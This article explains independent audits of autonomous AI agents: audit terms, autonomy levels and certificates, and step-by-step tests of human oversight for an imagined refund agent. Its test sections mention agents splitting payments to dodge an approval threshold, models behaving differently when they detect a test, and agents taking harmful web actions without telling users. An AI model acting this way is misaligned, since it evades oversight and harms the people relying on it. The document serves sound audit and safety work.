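# Independent audits of autonomous AI systems: how they test human oversight, score autonomy and handle conflicts of interest

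## What an independent audit of an autonomous AI system checks

An independent audit of an autonomous AI system is an assessment, against stated criteria, by a party that neither built nor operates the system. The auditor must determine whether the system can safely act with a given level of human involvement, for example whether a shop can let software pay refunds without an employee approving each one. Much of the vocabulary comes from older audits of factories, aircraft suppliers and company accounts, and its meaning in AI is not yet settled. There is also no common standard for these audits yet. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights non-profit, lists the forms that recent policy proposals take: independent audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, a single testing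 organisation, a government office that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

### Agents, autonomy and capability

The audited systems are AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. These actions include fetching information from a website and clicking a button on a user's behalf.

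Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research in *Defining AI Agents* and found no widely accepted definition of an agent. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. This is a practical problem for auditors because "agent" can refer to a program that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps or one that changes its behaviour over time, and these need different tests.

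Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers let it operate without involving its user, the person or AI that issued the request. Capability is what the agent can do, and developers mostly measure it with benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a good deal if it processes figures in the background all day without supervision. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision and grade it from level 1, where the user operates the agent, to level 5, where the user only observes.

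An auditor cannot tell from a high benchmark score how much freedom an agent should have. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a governance framework on this point, in which an assessment of the agent's capability informs the decision about its permitted autonomy but does not determine it. The consequences of a mistake also matter, and they depend partly on whether the action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the requirement for human approval as part of the autonomy design and reversibility as a property of the action. For example, deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible even if a person approves it.

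Audits are weakest at measuring autonomy. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the field lacks a standard way to classify or measure how autonomous an agent is. Without one, regulators may apply the same rules to a program that follows a fixed workflow and one that acts independently. Those rules could overburden the first program or leave the second with too little oversight.

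### Evaluation, audit, assurance and certification

People who work on AI often use these words interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI*. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define them more strictly, and a restaurant kitchen can illustrate their definitions.

An evaluation, in its narrow sense, is a measurement. The nearest term in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) is testing, which means determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. Reading a refrigerator's thermometer is a test, but the reading alone isn't enough to tell whether the refrigerator is cold enough.

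An audit needs requirements that are set beforehand. The auditor gathers relevant information and judges objectively how far the audited object meets them. A kitchen inspector, for example, reads the thermometer, goes through the cleaning log, watches the cooks and reports where the kitchen falls short of a hygiene code. Bogen similarly asks AI evaluators to define, before they run a test, which results would worry them.

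Assurance is the broadest of the four terms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it for all the ways to measure, evaluate and communicate whether an AI system deserves trust, with auditing as one specialism. For the restaurant, assurance is the whole routine of supplier checks, staff training, daily temperature logs and outside visits that gives diners a reason to trust the food. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws a sharper contrast, taken from business accounting. It describes an audit as a search for failures in outcomes, mostly after deployment, whereas assurance also covers the processes behind the outcomes, continues through the system's life and tries to improve it. The paper acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for all of this, and ISO/IEC explicitly list processes among the things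 one can audit, so the contrast is better read as a choice of emphasis than as settled usage.

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something has met specified requirements, like the certificate on the restaurant's wall. It is separate from an audit, though it can be based on one. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the issuer can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the kitchen later stops meeting the requirements. Accreditation is an authority's statement that the certifier itself is competent and impartial. There is little accreditation in AI so far. The UK government reported in September 2025 that none of the existing certifications of skill in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

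### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC also sort assessments by who performs them. A chef who inspects their own restaurant's kitchen makes a first-party assessment. A hotel that buys meals from the restaurant and sends its own inspector makes a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessment is made by someone who is independent of the restaurant and has no such interest, such as a certification body.

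An auditor from outside the organization is not necessarily a third party. A consultant who audits a restaurant's kitchen on the restaurant's behalf and under its control is still a first party. Kim and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, for anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include another department of the same company. The standards also disagree about regulators. ISO/IEC list regulators who enforce product-safety law among second parties, because they represent users. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party.

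Readers therefore learn less from the label than from the facts behind it. Bogen suggests checking whether the developer controls which systems the assessor sees, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings become public. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another party's control, from impartiality, which they explain as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. An auditor can be independent without being impartial, for example when nobody at the audited company (the auditee) gives the auditor orders but the auditor hopes to sell the company software next year.

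### Criteria, evidence and verdict

Auditors have to establish which criteria apply, what evidence counts, and how to reach a verdict from that evidence. The terms come from ISO's guidelines, whose fourth edition appeared in May 2026. Audit criteria are the requirements with which the auditor compares the evidence. Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The comparison produces findings, and the auditor reaches a conclusion after considering all of them. ISO wants auditors who work independently of one another to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. It is hard to see how they could unless the criteria, the rules for evidence and the method for reaching a verdict are all written down before the work starts.

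Many of the criteria for an autonomous system concern oversight capabilities, which are things people must be able to do to a running system, such as stop it, approve its actions or reconstruct what it did. These capabilities depend on the agent and on the software and staff around it, so an auditor cannot confirm them by testing the AI model alone.

For the shop whose agent pays refunds, one criterion might be that an employee can halt the agent within ten seconds. The shop could show the auditor a written procedure or a log from the last time somebody halted the agent, or it could let the auditor press the stop button while the agent is working. The procedure shows what the shop intends, and the log shows that the button worked once. The live test shows whether the button works now, at least under the conditions of the test.

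Suppose the button then works in 19 out of 20 attempts. The auditor needs a rule, set in advance, for whether that passes, and another for whether excellent record-keeping can compensate for a button that fails. If it can't, the rule is called a gate, which requires a minimum score on one criterion regardless of the other scores. Two auditors with identical test results but different rules could reach opposite verdicts.

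An audit's criteria can be too narrow. CDT gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too limited in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Auditors may also lack evidence. Assurance firms told the UK government that they lack access to information about the systems they assess. Auditees may withhold it to protect commercial secrets, because they put commercial delivery first, or because they do not know which information the auditor needs. A verdict deserves less confidence when the auditor saw less of the evidence, and some proposals grade that confidence as an assurance level.

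### How published AI audits compare

The most direct evidence on how far existing AI audits meet these expectations is a scoping review (a survey that maps what a body of literature contains) from August 2026. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) review what they call system integration audits, which examine how an AI model works with the data, software, people and other systems around it. They use aerospace as a comparison and open with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated and deployed control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors. Both were failures of system integration, which also includes an agent's stop buttons and approval steps.

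Almost nobody in AI uses the phrase "system integration audit", so the team could not search for it. In November 2024 they instead searched six databases for documents in which a word for AI appeared near a word for auditing, and added 77 documents from their own collection, bringing the total to 4,259. Reviewers then screened titles and abstracts. Two votes decided each case, and three reviewers settled disagreements by discussion. A document had to propose, conduct, support or review an audit of an AI system, and the audit had to go beyond the model to interactions with other parts. The team accepted each document's own use of the word "audit" rather than prescribing a definition. Full-text review left 58 documents.

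Of those 58 documents, 65.5 percent conceptualise or propose an audit approach rather than apply an existing one (the discussion section rounds this up to "over 66%"). Technical performance appears in 69 percent. Only four documents (6.9 percent) assess oversight, meaning who holds decision-making authority and whether they can exercise it.

The review gives no exact count of external auditors. Davis and colleagues write that most of the audits lack an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents do not specify an auditor's role. They put internal approaches at nearly 75 percent. That figure warrants some caution because it is close to the share left after subtracting the 25.9 percent of documents that involve outside vendors, and the absence of an outside vendor does not mean that the auditor was internal.

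They judge that these "audits" more closely resemble evaluations, based on three conditions drawn from aerospace practice: independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard or certification framework, and evidence from the same level as the risk, so that a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. Most of the corpus lacks independent external auditors. It also fails the condition on standards, since fewer than 5 percent of the documents refer to an established standard or certification, and the corpus as a whole uses more than 28 approaches to assess 33 different qualities. The documents mostly describe measurement by members of the organisation being examined, often with existing tools such as risk assessments.

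Davis and colleagues consider the condition on evidence "readily met" because they selected only documents that look beyond the model. Their own results suggest this is generous, since many of the documents equate a model's performance with that of the whole system. For example, one team set out to audit systems that classify melanoma but measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects).

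The review describes research papers better than it describes the audits companies can buy today. Its searches ended two years ago, it relied on academic databases, and it left out ISO's and IEEE's standards. General-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems make up only 29.3 percent of the corpus, and healthcare is the largest field of application. According to the review, developers and managers take large roles in these audits because they have the access to data, model parameters and remedies that the work requires. This explanation for the lack of outsiders probably applies to agent audits too, although the review is not a survey of them.

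## Autonomy certificates and two ways to measure autonomy

To limit an agent's freedom, an outside auditor needs a scale of freedom, a certificate that records the limit and a test of whether the agent keeps to it. Feng and colleagues sketched all three in 2025, and other researchers have since adopted the scale. The test's weakness is that it measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to limit how much freedom the agent takes.

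### One task at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with an imaginary agent, changing only the user's role from one level to the next. The agent always has the same model, the same tools (for browsing the web, running code, writing documents and operating on-screen menus) and the same computer, which it shares with its user. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

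At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent when needed. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. It can propose an action but does not act until the user approves.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides the work, for example by having the agent read the reports while the user analyzes the data. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

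At level 3, the agent leads and the user acts as a consultant. The agent revises its plan after the user's comments, asks which strands of the literature to pursue and checks its references with the user. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over the work directly.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan without asking for comments and chooses the datasets itself. It asks the user only for things like a password or approval of the report format it has picked.

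At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent works around any obstacle on its own and delivers a finished report with code and charts. The user can read its activity logs but can control it only with an emergency off-switch.

Each level requires the agent to have certain controls, which an auditor can check for. A level 2 agent must let the user and the agent hand work to each other, and a level 4 agent must seek approval for consequential actions, under conditions the user can adjust. Feng and colleagues admit that the approval control may be hard to get right, because the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and a bored user may approve requests without reading them.

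*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which concerns supply chains, describes an experiment that moves one agent through the five levels by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The level 1 prompt forbids actions that involve subjective judgement unless the user explicitly asks for them. The level 5 prompt tells the agent to keep trying solutions without involving the user. Such prompts encourage behaviour but don't enforce it, so an auditor can't take the developer's chosen level as proof of how the agent will act.

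### The certificate and the autonomy case

Feng and colleagues define an autonomy certificate as a digital document that sets the maximum autonomy level at which an agent may operate. This limit applies to one set of technical specifications (such as the model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a company.

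The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing, and an "autonomy case". This is modeled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. In the autonomy case, the developer states objectives, argues that the agent meets them, provides evidence and specifies where the argument applies. The developer must show that the agent behaves at the claimed level of autonomy and no higher.

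For the shop whose agent pays refunds, a level 4 case might state that the agent never pays more than $100 without an employee's approval. The argument would be that the payment software blocks larger sums, the evidence would be logs and test results, and the claim would cover only the shop's current payment system. The issuer then runs its own private tests. If the agent meets the objectives, the issuer grants the certificate. Otherwise, it asks for a revised agent, a revised case or both.

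The certificate stays with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it. Feng and colleagues expect this to help people who combine agents from several companies. A system of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while one of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or debug it.

The certificate can become invalid if the agent's specifications or environment change, for example if it gains a tool that can alter a database or moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer must then repeat the procedure, though the issuer may speed it up for a minor update. The proposal doesn't define a minor update, an important omission for commercial agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as a product whose efficiency improves daily,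 so a certificate tied to exact prompts and tools might not last long.

Users can also change a system's level of autonomy. By default, Claude Code requires a person to approve each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 percent by the 750th session. A certifier would have to assess such a product at its most autonomous setting or require the developer to prevent users from changing the level.

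### The assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose a test to help developers decide which level to claim and to help others check the claim. They call it an assisted evaluation because a user, either a person or another AI agent, stands by to help. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, T.
2. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches T, it counts as level 5.
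3. If it falls short, the user gives the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approvals and rejections, and keeps a log of it.
4. If the agent still falls short, the user moves to level 3 help, such as expert feedback, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches T.
5. The evaluator reads the autonomy level from the log of the successful round.

A level 1 result takes five rounds, which is expensive. The evaluator can save money by starting at the agent's expected level and then adding or removing help.

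Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 old refund requests and T is 90 correct decisions. These numbers are invented:

| Round | Help from the user | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (level 5) | 71 |
| 2 | Approves or rejects proposed refunds (level 4) | 84 |
| 3 | Also explains shop policy and gives feedback (level 3) | 93 |

The agent passes in the third round, so it is rated level 3. An agent's rating is the highest level *l* for which the score *s(l)* is at least T. With T at 80, this agent would be level 4, and with T at 70, it would be level 5. Feng and colleagues don't recommend a value for T, and a developer who could set T after seeing the scores could choose the agent's level.

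The pass in round 3 is also uncertain. With only 100 requests, a score of 93 is consistent with a true success rate of about 86 to 97 percent, and part of that range is below T. The result also depends on the helper, since an experienced employee would probably rescue more decisions than a new one.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for its own certification scheme, under which each higher autonomy level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. An agent that decided 91 refunds correctly on its own would reach level 5 under a flat threshold of 90, but not if level 5 required 97. The paper presents the rule as a design requirement and leaves the actual numbers to engineers. The rule seems sensible because nobody is there to catch the remaining errors at level 5.

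### Help needed and freedom taken

The assisted evaluation measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, while a certificate is a claim about the most freedom the agent will take. An agent may take either more or less freedom than it can succeed with.

A refund agent that never asks for help might get 71 of 100 decisions right alone and 93 when an employee volunteers advice, so the evaluation would put it at level 3. In a shop where nobody volunteers advice, it would handle every refund alone and get 29 in 100 wrong. A level 3 certificate based on this test would wrongly describe it as an agent that consults people.

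Suppose a very accurate agent requests approval for every refund, and nobody answers in the first round. If the agent waits, it fails and drops to a lower level, which correctly reflects its design. If the evaluator switches off the requests so that the test can proceed, the agent scores 97 and reaches level 5. The result therefore depends on how the test handles approval requests, which the proposal does not specify.

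Part of the problem is that Feng and colleagues describe two different measurements. They first say that an evaluation should measure the involvement "requested by an agent", which is a fact about the agent's behaviour. Their procedure then looks for the minimum involvement the agent needs to pass, which depends heavily on capability. A better model could therefore move an agent from level 3 to level 5 even if the developer had not changed when the agent consults the user. This is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

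A test for the certificate would put the agent in situations where it ought to stop and ask, and count how often it proceeds without asking. A single unapproved $500 payment would disprove the claim that the agent always seeks approval above $100, so an average is of little use. If the agent commits no violations in *n* independent trials, the tester can conclude only, with 95 percent confidence, that the true violation rate is below roughly 3/*n*, or about 1 percent for 300 trials. This limit applies only to situations like those in the test. The issuer's private tests could include such trials, although the proposal does not describe them.

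One set of runs could supply both measurements if the log recorded every request for help and every action the agent took without asking. The auditor should still report them separately. The shop can use the amount of help an agent needs to judge how much freedom would be sensible, and the trial results to check whether the agent respects the limit.

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by staff at ExxonMobil, uses its own five-level scales, one for capability and one for permission. A system's assessed capability sets a ceiling on its permitted level. Reviewers then choose a level at or below the ceiling where the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the system needs a redesign. The paper describes two deployed systems that run one level below their ceilings. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this without step-by-step supervision, but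 a person approves consequential repairs because an uncontrolled repair can corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself, but it may only advise because nobody can check its answers against an independent source, and a mistake in sizing equipment can't be undone once the equipment is in the well.

This is a company's own account of two decisions, and it includes no error rates or incidents from before and after. It is evidence that reviewers can apply the two scales, but much weaker evidence that applying them prevents harm.

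### Reading the code instead

An older method measures autonomy without running the agent. Stein, Cihon and colleagues presented it in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and Cihon, Stein and colleagues published a fuller version under the same title in 2025. They read the agent's orchestration code, the software that passes text to and from the model and carries out its actions. This costs less than a live test, and because the agent never runs, it can't cause harm during the assessment.

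Their taxonomy has two parts. Impact covers the actions an agent can take and the environment it can reach. Oversight covers how its steps fit together, when it consults a person and what people can see. Each of these five attributes gets a lower, middle or higher autonomy score. As a trial, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. The table shows how many applications they placed in each category after reaching a consensus.

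| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only: 0 | Preset tools: 2 | Can run any code: 8 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power: 1 | Isolated from the host machine: 2 | Reaches the internet and the host machine: 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence: 2 | Flexible but finite: 5 | No set end: 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user: 2 | Consults the user about stopping, or mixed settings: 1 | Never consults the user: 7 |
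| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users: 5 | Logs: 5 | No logs: 0 |

Most of the applications could run any code, and most never consulted the user after starting. All of them kept some record of what they did. The scores cover ten developer tools from about two years ago, so they are weak evidence about agents on sale now.

The trial is more useful as a check on whether different people read code the same way. Cihon and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.64 overall, 0.67 for orchestration and only 0.30 for actions. They attribute the low agreement on actions partly to developers adding their own tools or other frameworks, which complicates the review.

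The kappa of 0.30 for actions probably overstates the disagreement. Kappa is (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the share of rater pairs that agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. Eight of the ten applications fell into one category for actions, so *P*ₑ is about 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, and a kappa of 0.30 means that about 78 percent of pairs agreed. The same calculation for orchestration gives about 80 percent. Both percentages assume that the raters' individual scores had roughly the same spread as the consensus, and neither is precise with only ten applications.

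Code can be better evidence for a certificate than a benchmark score is, because it shows whether the software forces the agent to stop. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent seek human input after every step. But if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay. An auditor who checked only the first setting would wrongly certify that the agent always waits for a person.

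Code reveals much less about how the model uses the freedom it has. As examples, Cihon and colleagues list behaviour that emerges only in complex environments, adjustments to a user's replies and the effects of the agent's actions on its surroundings. Code that includes a human in the loop can also mislead an auditor, since one agent may talk to the user while several others work unsupervised. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it misses the interaction between user and agent. The two methods would work well in sequence. An auditor could read the code to find which limits the software enforces, then use live trials to test those that depend on the model's judgement. The auditor would need access to the code, which the developer of a commercial product may not grant.

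### Profiles and single levels

Code inspection produces five scores, and it isn't obvious how to turn them into one level. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, an article in an ACM journal, argue against trying. They describe a system by eight features, each scored from 0 to 5:

- how loosely people have specified its task, and how well it adapts to change;
- the breadth and depth of what it does;
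- the diversity of its environment, and how fast that environment changes;
- its independence from human intervention and from human oversight.

That allows 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different profiles.

The last two features, intervention and oversight, show what information a single level can leave out. A system may rarely need a person to step in, even though the law requires someone to watch it at all times. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, approve fewer actions in advance, but Anthropic found that they interrupt the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. A session in which the user approves nothing in advance but can redirect the agent at any moment has no obvious place on the five-level scale. The lack of advance approval matches level 5, but level 5 rules out redirecting the agent.

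Porter and colleagues warn that people may treat a "level 1" or "level 2" system as safe even when its surroundings change too quickly for anyone to supervise it properly. The same number can also mean different things on different scales. On one scale for cars, level 3 keeps a human ready to take over, but on one for ships it does not. The AI scales collected in *Defining AI Agents* also differ, with some based on the tasks a system can perform, some on the agent's role and others on the user's role.

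Feng and colleagues partly address this by tying the level on their certificate to particular tools and a particular environment. The certificate therefore keeps some of the detail, but that detail is lost when a salesperson or a regulator quotes only "level 4".

Profiles have been tested less than their detail suggests. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried INSYTE on systems they knew, and 15 of them thought it could be useful in their work. The trial covered usability and usefulness but did not test whether two teams would give the same system the same profile. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) rates six current systems on seven dimensions and describes its scores as provisional. It raised one score in July 2026 because of features released the month before, and it notes that a rater who rejected one of its distinctions would cap that score at a lower level.

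Researchers also disagree about which features belong in a profile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* uses four: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect the world), goal complexity and generality. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, published in *Nature* in August 2026, uses the same four. Porter and colleagues object that the four-feature profile merges freedom from intervention with freedom from oversight.

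Somebody still has to use the profile's scores to decide whether a shop may switch the agent on, for example by combining them in a formula. That step brings back some of the arbitrariness that the profile was meant to avoid. A profile may be most useful alongside the certificate, as a description of the system to which the permitted level applies.

### Certificates since 2025

Nobody appears to have issued the kind of autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues proposed, but others, including the consulting firm Accenture, have reused their autonomy levels.

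*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the scale to decide which products to document, with level 2 as the minimum. It recorded autonomy levels, approval requirements and emergency stops for 30 agents from public information, without testing the agents' behaviour. Only four of the 30 had agent-specific safety evaluations, and 135 of 240 entries on safety had no public information. An outsider could hardly assemble an autonomy case from that, so certification would depend on developers cooperating voluntarily or being required to by law.

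Newer proposals focus on how an agent can lose a level. In *Soei* (2026), a coding agent earns each level separately for each class of task by passing a gate, and it drops back automatically if repeated tests or results from real use get worse, for example after a model upgrade. This handles frequent updates better than a certificate that lapses whenever the specification changes, but it requires continuous access to the agent's results. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs institutions for economies of AI agents, reports that its certification scheme still lacks a formal protocol for issuing, renewing and revoking certificates. The scheme also has no fixed procedure for what an agent should do while its certificate is suspended.

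Governments have mostly let companies evaluate their own AI systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions on evaluation. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions fall into both groups because they let the company choose. The most explicit third-party certification scheme in the sample is in Dubai's international financial centre, where a data protection commissioner has the power to accredit certifiers.

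## Testing human oversight of one agent, step by step

Requiring an agent to ask a person before it pays a large refund makes it safer only if that person would refuse a wrong one. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as "There is a stop button", or test empirically whether overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene and override them. The checklist is cheap, but ineffective oversight can pass it. Empirical testing takes expertise and money, and its results may not hold in another workplace.

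Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using empirical tests wherever the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement as compliant after the fact. This is another reason to fix the pass criteria before the first trial.

The imaginary online shop whose agent pays refunds is an example of how such an audit could run. The shop wants a level 4 certificate, under which an employee must approve any refund above $100.

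### From Article 14(4) to six capabilities

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a useful source of criteria because it lists what human overseers should be able to do. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. A refund agent probably falls outside that category, so the shop would be borrowing the list rather than obeying it. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition with the amendments up to July 2026, paragraph 4 requires providers to enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

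- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

An auditor can't test these abilities as they stand. For example, nobody can directly observe whether an employee "remains aware" of a bias, but an auditor can count how many wrong refunds the employee approves. The table turns the list into six oversight capabilities, with invented thresholds.

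| Capability | Article 14(4) | Pass criterion | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | (e) | Any reviewer can halt the agent within ten seconds, and no payment starts afterwards | Screen recording; payment provider's records |
| Approve | (b), (c), (d) | No refund above $100 goes out without approval, and reviewers reject wrong ones | The request as the reviewer saw it; the decision; the time it took |
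| Limit permissions | (d) | The agent's account can do nothing outside a written list | List of credentials; refusals recorded by the payment and order systems |
| Log | (a), (c) | Someone who was absent can reconstruct a case correctly within 15 minutes | The log; the reconstruction; the script of the case |
| Escalate | (a) | The agent hands a doubtful case to a person before paying and gives the reason | Every record the agent opened and every message it sent |
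| Undo | (d) | Staff can restore the money and the records within 24 hours | Account balances and order records before and after |

The links for permissions and escalation are the least direct, since paragraph 4 mentions neither. Permission limits fit better under paragraph 3, which requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and covers measures the provider builds into the system.

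The law also divides the work between the system's provider and the company that uses it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. Paragraph 4 concerns what the provider makes possible, while the shop hires, trains and schedules the reviewers. If the reviewers miss wrong refunds, the auditor has to find out whether the software presented the requests badly or the shop gave its staff too many.

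### The operating environment and the configuration

Test results apply to the conditions of the test, so the auditor starts by describing where the agent will work. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, call this description an operational domain model. They show that the right level of detail is hard to choose. A model for an office robot that lists only "doors" doesn't distinguish wooden doors from translucent ones, which some sensors can't detect. A model with too much detail has more combinations than anyone can analyse.

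The term "refund request", like "door", can cover many different cases. The shop's model should at least separate claims with photographs from claims without them, and ordinary messages from those that contain instructions aimed at the agent. It might cover written requests in English for orders of up to $500, on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., with two reviewers on duty and at most 200 approval requests a day. Hawkins and colleagues also want evidence that the agent recognises when it has left its domain and then does something safe. For example, a request in Polish, or one that arrives at midnight, should wait for a person.

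The auditor then records the model version, system prompt, tools, permission rules and approval threshold. To check whether the test system and the live one differ, the auditor takes digital fingerprints of the files on both before and after the trials. These fingerprints don't cover a model that another company hosts and may update, so the auditor also needs the developer to confirm which version ran, preferably with its own records.

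*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, advises testers to assemble the whole system, configured as it will be deployed, and to inject faults such as delayed responses or contradictory results from different tools. The report is about systems of several agents, but a single refund agent depends just as much on the order database and the payment software.

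Hawkins and colleagues require testers to justify that the test environment represents the real one. This is difficult for payments, because a refund may sit in a queue forever in a test copy of the payment software, while the real software sends the money. The auditor could run most trials on the copy and the rest on the live system, with small refunds to accounts the auditor controls. Even a perfect copy would leave some doubt, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. During the trials, the auditor logs what the team does, who does it and when, along with any problems and how the team fixes them.

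### Running the six tests

For the stop test, the auditor picks random moments and asks whichever reviewer is on duty to halt the agent. Some of these moments should fall in the middle of a payment and some when many refunds are waiting. The auditor should measure the time until the last payment in the provider's records, not until the screen shows "agent stopped", because refunds already in the queue may still go out. Staff also need permission to stop the agent. Reid and colleagues list this authority as a separate control, and an employee who has to phone a manager first won't stop the agent within ten seconds.

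To test the approval step, the auditor first submits refunds of $99, $100.01 and $500, plus three refunds of $60 on one order to see whether the agent can get around the threshold by splitting a payment. The auditor then checks what the reviewer sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of file damage by AI agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files (some cases had both problems). For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Similarly, if a refund prompt shows an order number but not the amount or the recipient, the agent would pass a test of whether it asks for approval, but the reviewer would not have enough information to judge the refund.

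To test permissions, an auditor might tell the agent to send money to a new bank account or open the payroll file. If the agent declines, the auditor still knows little about what its permissions allow, since a differently worded request might succeed. A better test is to bypass the model and attempt the forbidden actions directly with the agent's own credentials. The auditor should also read the rules that staff have added since installation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules, such as one that allows every Python command, let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

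The log test follows a method from Reid and colleagues. The auditor gives employees the logs of finished cases and asks them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. The test measures their accuracy and speed. The auditor should also compare the log with the payment provider's records, because missing events can't be detected from the log alone. The agent's written reasons should be treated with caution, since they may not match how the model actually reached its decision. The test doesn't cover whether anyone could have altered the log afterwards, which depends on tamper-evident storage.

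Escalation is harder to script because the result depends on where the auditor hides the warning. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites through the screen. Many reached the page with the decisive fact and still took the harmful action, and those that went ahead almost never told the user. When the fact was in an email outside the agent's path, one configuration never opened the email and took the harmful action in 98.7 percent of runs. Another took the harmful action in 92.7 percent of runs and opened the email in 6 percent, or nine runs. It stopped in eight of those nine.

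The refund auditor should therefore put the sign of fraud in the customer's message in some trials and in a linked order in others. If the agent pays a suspicious refund, a record of the pages it opened shows whether it had checked the linked order. The trials should also include routine cases, because an agent that escalates everything would otherwise score perfectly. Asking many questions doesn't prove that an agent asks when it should. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

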